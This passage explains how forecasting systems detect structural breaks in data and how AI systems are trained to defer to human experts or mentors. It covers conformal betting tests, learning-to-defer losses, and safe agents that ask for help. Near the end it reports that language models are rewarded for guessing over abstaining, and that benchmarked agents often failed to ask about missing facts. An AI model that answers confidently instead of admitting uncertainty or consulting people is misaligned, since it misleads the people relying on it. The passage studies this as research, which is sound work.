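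A detector that needed more computation fitted twelve candidate models and measured how much better they would have forecast recent data. It beat a schedule that acted equally often at all five horizons, provided that a cautious statistical criterion chose the replacement. When the system instead adopted the model that had done best recently, forecasts for the next month got worse and those 18 months ahead improved by 0.4%. But changing the type of model made little difference to these series on average, so the study is good evidence about routine maintenance and weaker evidence about breaks, where the choice of model matters more.

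*DriftGuard* (2026) combines four detectors for supply-chain forecasts and raises an alarm when at least three agree. It reports detecting about 98% of changes, with a median delay of four to five days and a false-alarm rate of 3%. If that rate applied to every product every day, a company with 1,000 products would get 30 false alarms a day. Three of the detectors work from forecast errors, so their votes are less independent than they look. Only the fourth examines the inputs, so a change that shows up only there cannot raise an alarm.

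### Monitoring the inputs

If the distributor forecasts 13 weeks ahead, it has to wait 13 weeks to find out how wrong the first forecast after a break was. But the inputs are available immediately, so before anyone uses the forecast, a system can check whether they resemble the training data. Researchers call this check out-of-distribution detection.

A distance method finds the most similar past case and raises an alarm if that case is still far away. If past discounts ranged from 0 to 20 points, a discount of 60 is 40 points from the closest past case. With several inputs, someone has to decide how a 10-point difference in discount compares with a 10°C difference in temperature, and a poor choice can make strange cases look ordinary.

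A density method fits a probability distribution to past inputs and flags new inputs that are very unlikely under that distribution. It can miss inputs that are clearly abnormal. Suppose a system has 100 independent, normally distributed inputs, and a broken data feed replaces each one with its average. On a real day, some inputs would be well above average and others well below. But the all-average combination has the highest possible density, so the detector doesn't flag it.

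The third approach trains several models and measures how much they disagree. Training on past data makes them give similar answers for familiar inputs, but they can differ on unfamiliar ones. Models with the same design and data can also make the same mistakes, as the AI weather models tended to do on record-breaking days. A random forest can't extrapolate, so the disagreement among its trees eventually stops growing, even as inputs become more unusual.

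It would be simpler to use the model's own confidence, but this can be highest where the model knows least. Take a model that predicts whether a shop will sell out of a drink when the discount is $x$ points:

$$P(\text{sells out}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.2x-2)}}$$

The predicted probability of selling out is 50% at a discount of 10 points and 88% at 20. At 60 points it is 99.995%, although the training data included no discount above 20, and customers might take such a low price as a sign that something is wrong with the drink. Training set the boundary between shops that sell out and shops that don't, and the formula converts distance from that boundary into confidence. Neural networks that classify inputs usually produce their probabilities in a similar way.

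### Betting that something has changed

CUSUM's published false-alarm rates depend on the errors following a known distribution. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that in practice we usually don't know how the data behave before and after a change. Conformal tests avoid this assumption by using only ranks. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe how to use them to decide when a model needs retraining:

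1. Give each observation a score, such as actual sales minus the forecast.
2. Find where the newest score ranks among all the scores so far, as a fraction $p$ between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
3. Start with a capital of 1 and bet on the ranks. A bet that they will be high multiplies the capital by $1 + (p - 0.5)$, and a bet that they will be low multiplies it by $1 - (p - 0.5)$.
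4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches a threshold $c$.

If nothing has changed, $p$ averages 0.5 and no betting strategy makes money on average. The probability that the capital ever reaches $c$ is then at most $1/c$, so a threshold of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. After a break, the ranks bunch together. If they are typically around 0.9, a bet on high ranks multiplies the capital by about 1.4 each time and takes it from 1 to over 100 in 14 observations.

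The test takes fourteen weeks, compared with four for CUSUM, partly because it assumes less and partly because its guarantee against false alarms is much stricter. It still assumes that the order of the observations carries no information when nothing has changed. Raw sales with a Christmas peak violate this assumption every year, so the scores should come from a model that already accounts for the season.

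The capital also tends to shrink while conditions stay the same. After three such years it might be down to 0.001, and it would then have to grow 100,000-fold to reach 100. Vovk and colleagues therefore also tested a CUSUM version, which divides the current capital by its lowest past value. This version guarantees an average of at least $c$ observations before a false alarm.

They tried these tests on models trained to predict the quality ratings of white wines and then suddenly given red ones. The table shows the median number of red wines before the CUSUM version raised an alarm, with $c$ set to 10,000.

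| Model | Using the error with its sign | Using only the size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55 | 88 |
| Random forest | 68 | 221 |
| Nearest neighbour | 93 | 188 |
| Support vector regression | 156 | 721 |

Ignoring the direction of errors made detection much slower, which is a good reason for companies not to monitor only absolute or percentage errors. The neural network lost the most accuracy on red wines and triggered the fastest alarm. A score based on the distance to the most similar training wine needed only 29 red wines to detect the change, but it does not use the ratings, so it would react just as quickly to a harmless change.

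In some runs the capital eventually stopped growing because red wines had become the norm. A system that checks only whether evidence of change is still growing could therefore conclude that the trouble is over even though its model is still as wrong as before. To prevent this, an alarm should stay on until someone has dealt with it.

### Dating breaks in hindsight

Economists have long tested for structural breaks in completed records. The classic test, from the economist Gregory Chow, needs a suspected date. It fits one model to the whole record and separate models to the periods before and after the date, then compares the squared errors:

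$$F = \frac{(S - S_1 - S_2)/q}{(S_1+S_2)/(n-2q)}$$

Here $S$ is the sum of squared errors from the single model, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the sums from separate models for the two periods, $q$ is the number of coefficients in the model, and $n$ is the number of observations. Suppose sales over eight weeks were 1,010, 990, 1,020, 980, 710, 690, 720 and 680. Using a single average as the model gives $S = 182{,}000$. Using separate averages for the first and last four weeks gives $S_1 + S_2 = 2{,}000$, so $F$ is 540, which is very strong evidence of a break.

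If the date of the break is unknown, a computer can try every possible date. Splitting the same series one week earlier leaves squared errors of about 64,000, and splitting it one week later leaves about 69,000, which places the break after week 4. The Bai–Perron method extends this search to several breaks. For example, *Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One* (2026) uses it to date lasting changes in how evenly matched Formula One seasons were.

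These tests are much less useful while a break is happening. They need enough data on both sides of the break, so analysts commonly exclude the first and last 15% of the record as possible break dates. With three years of weekly sales, the tests can't date a break to the most recent 23 weeks, which are the ones a planner cares about.

Even in hindsight, it can be unclear whether or when conditions changed. *Optimal break tests for large linear time series models* (2025) examined whether the relation between oil prices and American economic output had changed. A standard test found instability most of the time, while the paper's own test gave mixed results that depended on model details. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) compared methods on simulated data with known break dates. The two leading methods often placed moderate breaks in a neighbouring period, and one of them did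 much worse when breaks were common.

A company can still use such tests to list past breaks and then measure how quickly its alarms would have detected them. It should treat the break dates as approximate, since an alarm that seems a week late may have been on time.

### The ADIA Lab competition

A prize competition in 2025 tested how well current methods detect structural breaks in artificial data. CrunchDAO ran the *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge* with a research institute in Abu Dhabi and gave entrants 10,000 series for training. Each series had a marked point where its mean, its variability or something less obvious might have changed. Entrants had to score how likely a break was at the marked point in each of 10,000 new series.

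CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Open Benchmark Challenge* reports that the entries in second to tenth place scored from 89.85% down to 86.72% on the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that an entry gives a randomly chosen series with a break a higher score than a randomly chosen series without one. Guessing gives 50%.

A score of 90% can make a detector sound like a better alarm than it is. If its outputs for series with and without a break follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate catches only about 57% of the breaks. If 1% of the series contain a break, about one alarm in ten at that threshold is correct. Unlike planners, the entrants also knew where any break would be and could see everything that came after it.

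*Structural Break Detection* describes the method that took seventh place in the competition. It computes several hundred statistics for each series, many of which compare the data before and after the marked point, and trains a classifier on them. By far the most important statistic measured the spread of the whole series, without comparing the two parts. A shift in level increases the overall spread, but the classifier may also have picked up on how the organisers generated the data, which wouldn't help with real sales.

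The 2026 edition was closer to real monitoring. CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab x Crunch* (2026) explains that entrants received the data one observation at a time and had to update their score after each one. A break could come anywhere, and half of the series had none. Real series break far less often, so a good result in this edition would overstate the share of alarms that are correct in practice.

### News and staff reports

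All the methods described so far can detect a break only after it affects the data, but news of a strike or a departing customer can arrive weeks earlier.

Such information is useful even when it is too vague to forecast from, because it changes how likely an alarm is to be right. In the earlier example, breaks occurred in 1% of weeks, and only 14% of the planner's alarms were right. If a report from the sales team raises the chance of a break to 20%, the same alarm has an 80% chance of being right.

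A system could make its CUSUM more sensitive after a warning. *Chapter 6* describes a "head start" for machines that have just restarted, which sets the running total to $h/2$, half the alarm threshold, instead of zero. With $h = 5$, this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of two standard deviations from 4.0 periods to 2.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 periods to 430. If a salesperson reports that a customer seems unhappy, the system could set that customer's total to 2.5. A false report would do little damage, because the total would soon drift back to zero.

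The delivery company in London uses a simpler method. Engineers can enter a future date for the system to retrain a model, for instance because a new contract will change demand in one area.

Language models could do some of this reading, but existing work mostly uses them after a break has happened. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) describes a system that finds a break in the data, then asks a language model to explain it using the break's date, size and direction and the three most relevant passages from a collection of documents. The explanation could help someone who has just received an alarm decide whether it is real. It could also mislead them, because something newsworthy happens most weeks and a model that has to explain a break will probably find a plausible cause. A useful check would be to give the system some false alarms and count how often it explains them anyway.

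### What detectors cannot do

No detector of unfamiliar inputs works for every kind of change, mainly because a detector learns from familiar data, while unfamiliar data could be almost anything. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems, but it also identifies conditions under which detection is possible and argues that some practical cases meet them.

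Perfect detection is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, a discount of 15 points may come from the distributor's old pricing policy or from a new one. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. If past discounts were 5, 10 and 15 points, a discount of 12 might be normal but not have come up yet, or it might be the first sign of a new policy. A detector will miss some changes if it accepts every value in the gaps, and raise false alarms if it rejects them all.

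*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) shows exactly when a change can be detected if the observations are independent. Roughly, there must be a list of patterns, each covering a fixed number of observations, such that every possible new condition makes at least one pattern more likely than any normal condition does. Suppose normal means average weekly sales between 950 and 1,050 cases. If sales fall to an average of 850, "a ten-week average below 900" is such a pattern. But if the company counts any average from 700 to 1,300 as normal, because promotions and seasons move sales that much, no method can detect the fall from the sales figures alone. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as normal before a detector can work, and if that range is too wide, the detector will miss real breaks.

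Detectors that examine only inputs also miss any change in the effects of those inputs. When a rival starts matching every price cut, the distributor's discounts look the same as before. The forecast errors reveal the change, but only in discount weeks, when the forecast is now 200 cases too high. If there is a discount one week in five and ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 50, each discount week adds about 3.5 to the running total and the four weeks between discounts subtract about 2. The alarm comes around the second or third discount, five or ten weeks after the rival first matches one. An alarm triggered by any single error beyond three standard deviations would probably detect the change at the first matched discount, as would a person who looked at the results of that promotion.

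The opposite mistake is to raise an alarm over unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well. Vovk and colleagues point out that a model that copes with a change in its inputs doesn't need retraining. The newer AI weather models, for example, generally forecast record temperatures better than the physics-based ensemble, so handing over every forecast beyond the old records would probably have made the forecasts worse. Distance from the training data is a reason to check a forecast, but only comparison with the outcome can show whether the model is wrong there. Waiting for the outcome brings back the delay that monitoring the inputs was supposed to avoid.

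## How AI systems are trained to defer

To defer sensibly, a system has to compare its own chance of being right with a person's. Detecting a structural break isn't enough, because the break may have made people less accurate too. Researchers train systems to make this comparison using records of past decisions, so the training can fail when conditions change.

### Chow's rule

The earliest rule looks only at the machine. In 1957 C. K. Chow studied programs that recognise characters and can reject one instead of guessing. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection $c$. If the program's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing costs $1-p$ on average, so the program should reject the character when

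$$1-p > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 1-c$$

With a rejection cost of 0.2, the program answers whenever it is at least 80% sure.

Chow's rule ignores how well a person will handle the cases the model rejects. When a program rejects a smudged character, the clerk who receives it may not be able to read it either. Suppose the distributor's model predicts which shops will sell out of a drink, and is 60% sure about each of two shops. The planner used to manage one of them and would be right about it 90% of the time, but only 55% of the time about the other. Chow's rule would defer on both shops or neither, because it depends only on the model's confidence.

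### Comparing the machine with the person

Learning to defer, which dates from 2018, adds the person to the calculation. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. Let $x$ be the inputs for a case, $y$ the correct answer, $h(x)$ the machine's answer and $m$ the person's. Let $r(x)$ be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides. With a cost $c$ for taking up the person's time, the loss on one case is

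$$(1-r(x))\,\mathbf 1[h(x)\neq y] \;+\; r(x)\,\big(\mathbf 1[m\neq y]+c\big)$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The system pays for the machine's error if it decides, and for the person's error plus the cost if it defers.

Now take all the cases with the same inputs. If the machine's best answer is right with probability $p(x)$ and the person's with probability $q(x)$, deciding costs $1-p(x)$ on average and deferring costs $1-q(x)+c$. Deferring is cheaper when

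$$q(x)-c > p(x)$$

If the penalty for deferring is 0.05, the system should defer to the planner on the shop the planner used to manage, because 0.90 − 0.05 is more than 0.60. It should handle the other shop itself, because 0.55 − 0.05 is less than 0.60. Under this rule, even a perfect model of the inputs should sometimes defer, because the person may know something that isn't in the inputs, such as a broken-leg cue.

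The same reasoning covers forecasts of quantities. The system defers when the person's expected squared error, plus the cost, is smaller than its own.

### Making the rule trainable

Neural networks are hard to train on this loss because it counts errors. Training makes small changes to a network's weights to lower the loss, but most small changes don't change any decisions, so the number of errors stays the same. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that leads to the same decisions.

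Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag derived the first surrogate with this property for deferral in 2020. They treated "defer" as one more possible answer. The network divides a total share of 1 among the ordinary answers and the deferral option, and the system picks whichever gets the largest share. For one training case, the loss is

$$-\log s_y \;-\; \mathbf 1[m=y]\,\log s_\perp$$

where $s_y$ is the share given to the correct answer and $s_\perp$ the share given to deferral. The first term pushes the network towards the correct answer. The second pushes it towards deferral, but only on cases that the person got right.

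To see why this works, average the loss over all cases with the same inputs. Each answer $k$ then carries a weight equal to its true probability, and deferral carries a weight of $q(x)$. The loss is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights:

$$s_k = \frac{P(y=k\mid x)}{1+q(x)}, \qquad s_\perp=\frac{q(x)}{1+q(x)}$$

If a shop has a 70% chance of selling out and the planner is right 80% of the time, scaling the scores to total 100% gives 39% for "sells out", 17% for "doesn't" and 44% for deferral, so the system defers. It defers exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the machine. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) includes the cost of consultation by reducing the weight on deferral.

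### The data on human decisions

Each case used to train a deferral system needs the inputs, the correct answer and the answer that a person gave. Companies usually have the person's answer only for cases that a person happened to handle. Even the planners' records described earlier are a poor substitute, because planners chose their figures after seeing the model's forecast. The records show how well planners adjust a forecast, but training requires data on how well they forecast without seeing the model's.

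Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, tried to train a deferral system on few human decisions. Their system uses a handful of a person's past answers to predict which other cases that person would get right, and uses the predictions as extra training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, a deliberately weak classifier was right 76.3% of the time by itself. With 100 answers per person to learn from, the classifier and the people together were right about 89% of the time.

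That would be encouraging for a company that has only a few weeks of decisions since a break. But the experiment used simulated people, each always right on eight categories and always wrong on the other two. Real planners' errors are much harder to predict, and the method is sensitive to inconsistency in the first few answers. Ramgolam and colleagues also had the correct answer for every photograph, but after a break correct answers are scarce too.

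The strength of the simulated people mattered a great deal, as the change in accuracy from adding them shows.

| Categories the person knows | System that adapts to each person | System that treats everyone alike |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | −3.6 points | −11.8 points |
| 5 of 10 | +4.9 points | −3.8 points |
| 8 of 10 | +12.7 points | +9.3 points |

Training a system to defer doesn't guarantee that deferral helps. Ramgolam and colleagues found that deferring to weak helpers made the results worse, although a system that followed the best rule would never have consulted those helpers.

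### Why the learned rule can fail in a break

Suppose a system has learned from three ordinary years that people are right 80% of the time, and that consulting them carries a penalty of 0.05. On a new case, its confidence is 95%. Deferring would score 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, which is less than 0.95, so the system decides the case itself.

A structural break has lowered the machine's actual accuracy to 50% and the person's to 65%. Deferring is now worth 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60, compared with 0.50 for not deferring, so the system should have deferred. It didn't because it applied the right rule to accuracy estimates from before the break.

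The system's overconfidence causes more of the harm here. While it reports 95% confidence, it would not defer even to a perfect person, who would score only 0.95 after the 0.05 penalty for deferring. Once its confidence is corrected to match its actual accuracy of 50%, it should defer to anyone who is right more than 55% of the time. It still needs an estimate of the person's accuracy, because if the break had reduced that to 52%, deferring would have made things slightly worse.

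An alarm can correct both numbers. Let $P$ be the probability that a break has occurred, given the alarm. The machine's expected accuracy is then $0.95(1-P)+0.50P$ and the person's is $0.80(1-P)+0.65P$. Deferring pays when

$$0.75-0.15P > 0.95-0.45P, \quad\text{or}\quad P>\tfrac23$$

This threshold is high. A false alarm lowers accuracy by 0.20 per decision, because it replaces a very good model with a fairly good person, while a justified alarm raises it by only 0.10. In the earlier examples, between a seventh and a half of alarms were right, so a company that deferred on every alarm would lose accuracy overall.

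The threshold for deferring falls quickly when mistakes during a break do more harm. If each mistake does five times the usual harm, a justified deferral gains 5 × 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.70, and deferring is worthwhile once the alarm has a 22% chance of being right. A hospital may therefore be right to defer on a doubtful alarm even if a soft-drinks distributor would not be.

### Learned deferral on unfamiliar images

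Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested how well deferral holds up when the inputs change in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* They trained systems to detect the eye disease glaucoma using about 101,000 photographs of the retina. Two of the systems learned when to defer. Five others only estimated their own uncertainty and deferred when it passed a threshold. Wundram and Baumgartner then added noise or blur to the test photographs. If a system defers the right cases, its accuracy on the cases it keeps should rise as it defers more.

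On noisy photographs, one of the learned systems got worse the more it deferred, because it deferred images it would have classified correctly. It had learned a shortcut in training and mostly deferred photographs of diseased eyes, whether or not it could classify them correctly. The other learned system sometimes deferred less when Wundram and Baumgartner lowered its penalty for deferring, which should have made it defer more.

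Some of the uncertainty thresholds held up better, depending on how uncertainty was measured. The best method, SWAG, estimates a range of plausible weights for the network, draws ten sets from that range and checks how much their answers vary. A widely used alternative, which switches off random parts of the network, did badly even on ordinary photographs.

The study covers one dataset and only two learned systems, and noise is a crude approximation of a structural break. Wundram and Baumgartner also tried photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. None of the systems classified these acceptably, so there was no point in testing which photographs to defer. In a case like that, the right policy is to stop using the model altogether rather than deferring case by case.

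### Updating the estimate of human accuracy

People's accuracy on the same task changes over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A system that has learned only people's average accuracy will defer too little when they are fresh and too much when they are tired.

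Mou and colleagues added a memory to the part of the network that decides when to defer. The memory receives the outcome of the most recent case deferred to the person. They tested the system on CIFAR-10 with simulated people whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. It raised accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over a standard system. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, though the smallest could have been chance. They also tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, whose fatigue they exaggerated to make the methods easier to tell apart. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.792 to 0.836.

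Very little of this came from feedback on the person's answers. Without that feedback, the system lost at most 0.36 points on the photographs. It had mostly learned from past data when people usually tire, and a structural break can make that pattern wrong too. Feedback became more useful when the simulated annotators suddenly became less accurate than their records implied, but it still added no more than about 0.6 points when their accuracy fell by 15 points.

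The method also assumes that the task itself stays the same, so it can correct the 80% in the example above but not the 95% that stopped the system from deferring.

Mou and colleagues point out another weakness of feedback. The system gets a person's results only on the cases it defers to them. If it stops deferring to someone during a bad spell, it can't detect that their performance has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still deferring to that person occasionally to check.

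### Learning while the system is in use

Dang and colleagues built random experimentation into the training. Their system learns continuously from a changing group of people or other models, and gets feedback only on whether the action it chose was right. It sometimes picks an action at random instead of the one it rates highest. They prove that its average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero as it makes more decisions, under assumptions about how well the surrogate loss fits the problem.

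A fixed strategy is a weak standard when a break occurs. Suppose the example's break comes halfway through and doesn't show in the inputs. A system that always decides is right 95% of the time before the break and 50% after it, for an average of 72.5%. One that always defers averages 67.5% after subtracting the penalty for deferring. A system that switched from deciding to deferring at the break would average 77.5%, but the guarantee is only that the average will approach 72.5%, the better of the two fixed strategies.

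The random choices also become rarer with time. In an experiment with 100,000 news articles, Dang and colleagues set the chance of a random choice after $t$ articles to $10/\sqrt t$, with a maximum of one half. By the end, the chance was about 3%, divided among four topics and up to three simulated experts, so the system consulted each expert at random about once in 220 articles. It would be slow to learn about a break that came then. Making random choices more often after an alarm would help, but in medicine or transport such choices may be unacceptable.

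Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, avoid random choices by training a model on an archive of past data. The model assumes that the world moves between a few hidden regimes, each with its own relation between the true figures and the forecasters' errors. In use, the system updates the probability of each regime with every new figure, even if it consulted nobody. Consulting one forecaster also updates the estimates for the others. If two forecasters' deviations have a correlation of 0.8, seeing one forecaster's deviation removes 64% of the variance in the estimate of the other's.

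On three real datasets, the system had total costs 1% to 10% lower than those of eight alternatives. The forecasters it consulted were other models, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform with people. The regime probabilities change in use, but the regimes stay as defined from the archive. The method therefore suits recurring conditions, such as El Niño years. In a pandemic, it would use the closest old regime, even if the match was poor.

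### Training on simulated breaks

If the archive contains too few breaks, designers can simulate more. For example, they could cut the distributor's past sales by 30% from a random week onward, run the old model on the altered figures, and train the system to defer where the model fails. The model's half of the comparison with human judgment is easy to produce this way, because a computer can rerun the model thousands of times.

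The human forecasts are harder to obtain because nobody knows what the planner would have forecast in a crisis that never happened. Planners would have to forecast the altered weeks as an exercise. If designers skip this and assume that people stay 80% accurate, the system will learn to defer too readily.

Montreuil and colleagues measured how much knowing the possible regimes in advance can help. Allowing for switches between regimes cut loss by 43% on artificial data that contained them, and raised it by only about 2%, from 0.114 to 0.116, on artificial data that didn't. These results are a best case, because they gave the model the correct description of the regimes.

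Real breaks will differ from the simulated ones. In the glaucoma study, some systems coped with artificial noise and blur, but all of them failed with a new camera. A system may also learn to recognise the simulation, as one entrant in the structural break competition may have done. Simulated breaks should therefore vary in kind as well as size, and the test should use a kind absent from training.

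### Agents that ask a mentor

A more cautious approach is to defer whenever a situation is unfamiliar, without estimating anyone's accuracy. The theory on this mostly concerns agents, which are systems that take a series of actions and are affected by the results. The agent can ask a mentor, usually a person, what to do.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to explain why an agent needs help. The agent has two possible actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. It can't tell them apart beforehand, so if it learns by trial and error, it has an even chance of getting low rewards forever. It can avoid this risk by asking a single question of a mentor who knows which action is better.

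*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats each decision as carrying some chance of irreparable harm. The chance of surviving every decision is the product of the chances of surviving each one. An agent with a 1% risk per decision has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 decisions, so a low average error is not good enough.

They first prove a negative result. In general, an agent must either keep asking constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can do better under two further assumptions. The mentor has to follow a rule simple enough to learn, and advice has to carry over between similar situations:

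$$\big|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, $\mu$ is the chance that an action avoids catastrophe, and $L$ is a constant. If two situations are close, the mentor's action in one is nearly as safe in the other. An agent that asks for advice only in situations far from those it has already asked about can therefore become almost as safe as the mentor, while the share of decisions on which it asks approaches zero.

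"Vanishing" can be very slow. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, and the number of questions over $T$ decisions grows roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent with one feature asks about 10% of the time over 10,000 decisions. With ten features it asks about 66% of the time, and still 53% over a million decisions. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs.

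### Pessimism as a reason to ask

An agent can also become cautious by planning for the worst. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many models of the world and weights them by how well they fit its experience. It keeps just enough of the most probable models to cover a fixed share of the total weight, then picks the plan whose worst case across those models is best.

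Extra pessimism makes an agent avoid plans that it hasn't seen work. Suppose four models have weights of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%. An unusual plan would earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under the first three, while the ordinary plan would earn 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. An agent that covers 85% of the weight considers only the first two models and chooses the unusual plan, which has the better worst case (0.8 against 0.7). A more pessimistic agent that covers 95% also considers the third model and chooses the ordinary plan, which now has the better worst case (0.6 against 0.1).

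The agent hands control to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do clearly better than this worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least approaches the mentor's, that it defers less and less often, and that with high probability it never causes a kind of event that hasn't happened before. They assume that the true world and the mentor are both among the models the agent considers. The set of models can be vast, but then no computer could do the calculation exactly.

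Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out treating a disastrous reward of $-L$ as possible. After long experience of good rewards, it has much to lose and little to gain from anything new. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, the mentor takes over. If the agent expects a reward of 1 unless disaster strikes, with probability $u$, this happens when

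$$(1-u)-uL \le -1, \quad\text{or}\quad u\ge\frac{2}{L+1}$$

With $L=99$, a 2% chance of disaster is enough to make the agent defer. Ebtekar and Cohen contrast this with deferral based on learned success rates, which doesn't cover conditions the agent has no model for. An agent that defers at a 2% risk would not report 95% confidence after a break it could detect, because it couldn't rule out disaster in conditions it had never encountered.

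### Does the mentor know what to do?

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. If the mentor is right 65% of the time in the new conditions, the agent is guaranteed to do about as well. If the agent would have been right 50% of the time on its own and the mentor only 40%, asking the mentor makes the results worse, even though the guarantee still holds.

Ebtekar and Cohen require the mentor only to know one safe action, not to recognise every dangerous one. This is realistic for a driver who can pull over or a doctor who can order another test, but less realistic when a break has made the usual safe action unsafe. In early 2020, a hospital that kept to its normal routine was taking a risk that few of its managers could have assessed. The experts who forecast chikungunya in the Americas also struggled with an unfamiliar disease, and a system that deferred to them would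 have repeated their errors.

A second problem is that some breaks leave the inputs looking familiar. When a rival starts to match the distributor's price cuts, for example, the discounts look the same as before. An agent that asks only about unfamiliar inputs will reuse the mentor's old advice. Plaut and colleagues let the consequences of an action change over time, but they assume that the mentor's policy is fixed and that its earlier advice still applies, so their guarantee doesn't cover this case.

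Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be a person or any policy already known to be safe, which could be as simple as repeating last week's order. If a distributor has a simple fallback that adapts to breaks, that fallback may be a better mentor than a planner who is guessing.

### Language models that guess instead of asking

Standard ways of scoring language models reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Training on such scores teaches a model to answer every question.

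A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If each one costs $w$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only when

$$p-w(1-p)>0, \quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{w}{1+w}$$

With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer when it is more than 75% sure. This is Chow's rule again, and it depends just as much on accurate probabilities.

Asking a question is often better than abstaining, because the answer may let the model finish the task. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether AI agents ask when they need to. They hid three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks by omitting information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. Agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question concerned one of the hidden facts. The table shows the results for database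 tasks. A pass means at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passes with all facts supplied | Passes when it must ask | Hidden facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On programming tasks, pass rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Stronger models have since replaced all four models tested, so the figures describe early 2026. The pass rates also understate how often the models asked about hidden facts. A model that asks about each hidden fact 61% of the time will ask about all four in a typical task only about 14% of the time, if the chances are independent.

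The agents usually had to start work before they could notice what was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the hidden facts when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A system that decides whether to defer before it looks into a case will therefore miss many reasons to defer.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. The score was the harmonic mean of the share of hidden facts the model asked about and the share of its questions that were relevant. A model that finds 80% of the facts by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. After training, the model asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on one kind of task also improved its results on the other,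 which suggests that it had learned a general skill for noticing missing information. Trinh and colleagues mention a 2025 project that also used reinforcement learning, but on requests whose ambiguities were visible from the start.

This is good evidence that training can teach a model to ask, but weaker evidence about structural breaks, because the simulated colleague always knew the answer. Every task was also missing at least three facts, so the results don't show how often the trained model would ask unnecessary questions when a request was already complete, as most ordinary requests probably are.

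### Limiting needless deferral

A system that can hand over hard cases may hand over too many. The obvious way to control this is to adjust the cost $c$ in the deferral rule. When Montreuil and colleagues raised the cost of consulting another forecaster on one dataset, the share of forecasts for which their system did so fell from 100% at a cost of 0 to about 61% at 0.8 and zero at 6.4. The cost should reflect what a handover takes, including the other work that the person puts aside.

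The control can be hard to set. Wundram and Baumgartner had to train ten versions of each learned system with different penalties, and slight changes to them sharply changed how much the systems deferred. Uncertainty thresholds are easier to adjust because they don't require retraining, but some systems that used them also jumped to deferring everything.

A related problem is that a system choosing among several people or models can send nearly every case to the one with the best record. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) changes the training loss so that the system needs more confidence before it defers to an expert who is expensive or already gets most of the cases.

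A quota is simpler. The company decides that planners can review, say, 50 of its 1,000 products a week, and the system defers the 50 with the largest expected gain. The quota should be a maximum, not a target. If only 10 products would benefit in a quiet week, filling the quota means 40 needless handovers, each costing 0.20 in the earlier example.

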